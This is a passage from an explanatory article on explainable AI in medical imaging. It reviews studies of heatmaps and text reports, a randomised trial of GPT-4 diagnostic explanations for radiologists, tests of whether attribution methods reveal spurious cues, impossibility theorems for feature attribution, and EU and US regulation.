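A box with a report also scored highest for understandability, at 4.18. The heatmap alone scored 2.73, lower than no explanation (3.24), and participants thought it slowed them down. A report with a heatmap scored lower than a report alone on both measures in the table, so adding one explanation to another can make the result less useful.

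Each participant saw only two cases per format, one where the AI's diagnosis was correct and one where it was wrong, so the ratings may partly reflect the particular images and texts. In one printed example, the AI's diagnosis is atelectasis, a collapse of lung tissue, but the report below it describes a pneumothorax. A careful reader can catch that contradiction, whereas a heatmap contains no statement that could contradict the diagnosis.

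Wagner and Schlippe also found that, across all formats, 50% of participants trusted the false AI diagnoses. Heatmaps led to the most false decisions, but even with the highly rated combination of a box and a report, 32% of the participants' diagnoses were false and another 20% were partly false. Preference does not follow overlap with marked regions either, since the two radiologists in the Hyderabad audit preferred the heatmaps that overlapped less.

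### Which explanations improve diagnoses

A randomised experiment can separate what doctors like from what helps them. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists from the United States 20 published patient cases with CT or MRI images. The radiologists wrote their diagnoses as free text. A control group of 24 worked without AI, and the others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, by now an old model:

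| Advice | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| List of five possible diagnoses | 30 | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step explanation | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Only the step-by-step explanations clearly raised accuracy, but the three groups found their advice about equally helpful, so a survey of their opinions would not have shown the difference in accuracy. GPT-4 on its own scored higher than every group of radiologists.

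According to *Medizinische Diagnosen*, LMU München's press release on the experiment, step-by-step explanations helped doctors to recognise errors. This is true compared with the lists, since radiologists adopted a wrong first diagnosis from a list in 63 to 80% of cases and a wrong diagnosis with a step-by-step explanation in 30%. But the group that saw a single diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely, in 25 to 31% of cases.

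The advantage of step-by-step explanations over a single diagnosis may come mostly from correct advice. GPT-4 was right on 16 of 20 cases when it reasoned step by step, instead of 15. That one case is 5% of the test, so it could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points between the two groups. Spitzer and colleagues still found an advantage for step-by-step explanations after adjusting for whether the advice was correct. They found no significant effect when they kept only cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across the formats, but this also removed the cases where the advice could make the largest difference. After they adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain over no AI was 4.6 points.

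The experiment did not test heatmaps, so the 12.2 points are not evidence for or against them. It also does not show that GPT-4's explanations were faithful. Radiologists in the step-by-step group still adopted correct diagnoses 94% of the time when the explanation contained errors. The quality of the explanation seems to have mattered less to them than whether the diagnosis was right.

A combined or calibrated heatmap would need to be tested in the same kind of experiment, with random assignment and cases in which the model is wrong. Until then, a doctor who sees two heatmaps disagree has little basis for choosing between them. Aktas, Durak and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, warn against picking the one that fits the doctor's opinion. They recommend consulting validation data, reporting the disagreement to the vendor or the hospital's informatics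 team, and judging the image independently.

### False cues that nobody suspects

During development, heatmaps could still help developers find faults such as the hospital label. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether heatmaps reveal such a cue when the developer doesn't know about it. The team trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one category a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

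They then pasted the cue into new images that the model had assigned to other categories. If the model moved more than 85% of these images to the cue's category, it counted as misled. A normal model had to move fewer than 10% for every cue. This test establishes, without a heatmap, what the model relies on.

The table compares heatmaps for models that estimate a child's age group from a hand X-ray, with a hospital tag as the cue. The similarity score is 1 for identical pictures and close to 0 for unrelated ones, and the ideal heatmap highlights only the tag:

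| Comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misled model and ideal heatmap, images with tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Misled and normal model, images without tag | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Normal model and ideal heatmap, images with tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row is encouraging because a developer who suspects the tag can look at images that contain it and see the heatmap highlight it. In the last row, however, the heatmap also highlights the tag for a model that ignores it, so a highlighted tag does not prove that the model relies on it. Guided backpropagation was best at marking the tag in misled models but also produced the strongest false alarms, which fits Sixt and colleagues' criticism of the method. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the testers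 knew about it.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that heatmaps give no clear warning if the developer only looks at images without the tag. By their own rule of thumb, however, scores of 0.35 to 0.39 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps of the two models did differ. But a developer rarely has a normal model for comparison, and a difference alone does not identify the cue. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes their general conclusion and proposes another measure. According to its subtitle, some explanations "may be effective" for detecting unknown cues.

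Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who were not warned about false cues gave models misled by them a median of 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad heatmaps, so the heatmaps made them more cautious but did not lead them to reject the models. With a warning, the SmoothGrad median was still 3. Participants rejected the misled models, with a median of 2, only when they had both a warning and TCAV, a method that measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user has named.

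### One score for opposite behaviour

A theorem by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, sets another limit, on what a user can infer from an attribution score about the model's response to a change in the input. It covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

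The theorem also requires that the feature can vary continuously around its current value and that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of interest, as a black image usually does. The family of models must be able to combine any behaviour of interest inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do.

Suppose a user sees only the scores and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has within the range. Under these conditions,

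$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of detecting a behaviour when the model has it, and specificity is the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the model doesn't. A coin toss would score 0.5 on both, so these scores don't guarantee better results than guessing.

An invented example with a single pixel shows why. The pixel has a brightness of 0.8, and the baseline is black:

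| Brightness | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 (actual image) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

By completeness, the pixel gets the same score in both models, 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, even though making the pixel slightly brighter raises the output of model A and lowers that of model B. A model can also use the hospital label when the label's score is zero, because the output may be equal at the baseline and at the actual value but change sharply in between.

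The guarantee concerns the worst case over all models in the family, and the methods might work better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested small networks on three sets of simple images. They checked whether the scores showed which way a pixel changes the output and whether the output is sensitive to that pixel. Integrated gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed about as well as guessing. The tests included no models that process text, and they covered only single pixels, which usually matter little, so they don't measure how well a heatmap identifies a larger region.

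The alternative they propose is to run the model many times. To find out whether a feature matters, a program tries $n$ random values of it and reports an effect if the output changes by more than $\varepsilon$ at least once. If the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature and the values come from a range of width $\delta$, this test never raises a false alarm and has a sensitivity of

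$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

If the fraction is 0.1, 20 runs detect a real effect with a probability of 88%, and 45 runs with 99%. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several features may act together. For a watermark of 10 pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a sensitivity above 90% requires about 20,000 runs. At the speed Xiong and colleagues measured for RISE, that would take about 13 minutes per question, which is practical during development but too slow for a moving car.

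### How far the two corrections help

The theorem also applies to averages of complete and linear methods. If the weights add up to 1, the combined scores add up to the same total, so the average is complete and linear too. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that every such method can give a feature of a single model the same score, whatever the model's behaviour near the image. Agreement between integrated gradients and SHAP is therefore no evidence about that behaviour. Including an occlusion test in the average adds new information, but the test is easier to interpret by itself.

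Aggregation also offers little help with the false alarms in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment, because all four methods shared them.

Marked regions can sometimes help reveal cues that nobody anticipated. If a radiologist has outlined the heart and much of the heatmap lies outside the outline, the developer has a reason to investigate, even if nobody had considered that the model might be using a label in the image. This works only if the heatmap is faithful and the checked images contain the cue. Calibrating the heatmap to the outline would hide the mismatch. MedFocus could not name the label, since its list contains only anatomical regions.

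People mark only what they think is relevant, so a developer has no outline to check for something like a blurred background. Reliance on a false cue inside the marked region, such as a scanner's typical texture, would count as a success. A developer can use the marked region to choose which area to alter in repeated runs, but it does not resolve the ambiguity of the scores in Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem. Testing whole areas has some theoretical support. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups of features can work.

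### What EU and US rules ask for

Neither the European Union nor the United States requires heatmaps for medical AI, according to Aktas and colleagues. The EU's AI Act classifies many medical devices with AI as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these devices so that hospitals and doctors can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions that cover performance, limitations, logging and human oversight. These duties will apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, after a postponement that took effect in July 2026. The Act's right to an explanation of a decision does not cover medical devices, and EU data protection law gives patients no general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted decision.

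In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical image analysis software as a medical device, whether or not the software explains its output. In 2024 the FDA and the Canadian and British authorities published non-binding principles on transparency. Under these principles, makers should describe a device's intended use, performance, limitations and data and, where appropriate, how its model works.

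A maker who adds a heatmap anyway has no common standard for judging its quality. Aktas and colleagues cite a review of 490 radiology studies that used deep learning between 2016 and 2021. Of these, 179 included some form of explanation, and only one of the 179 formally measured its quality.
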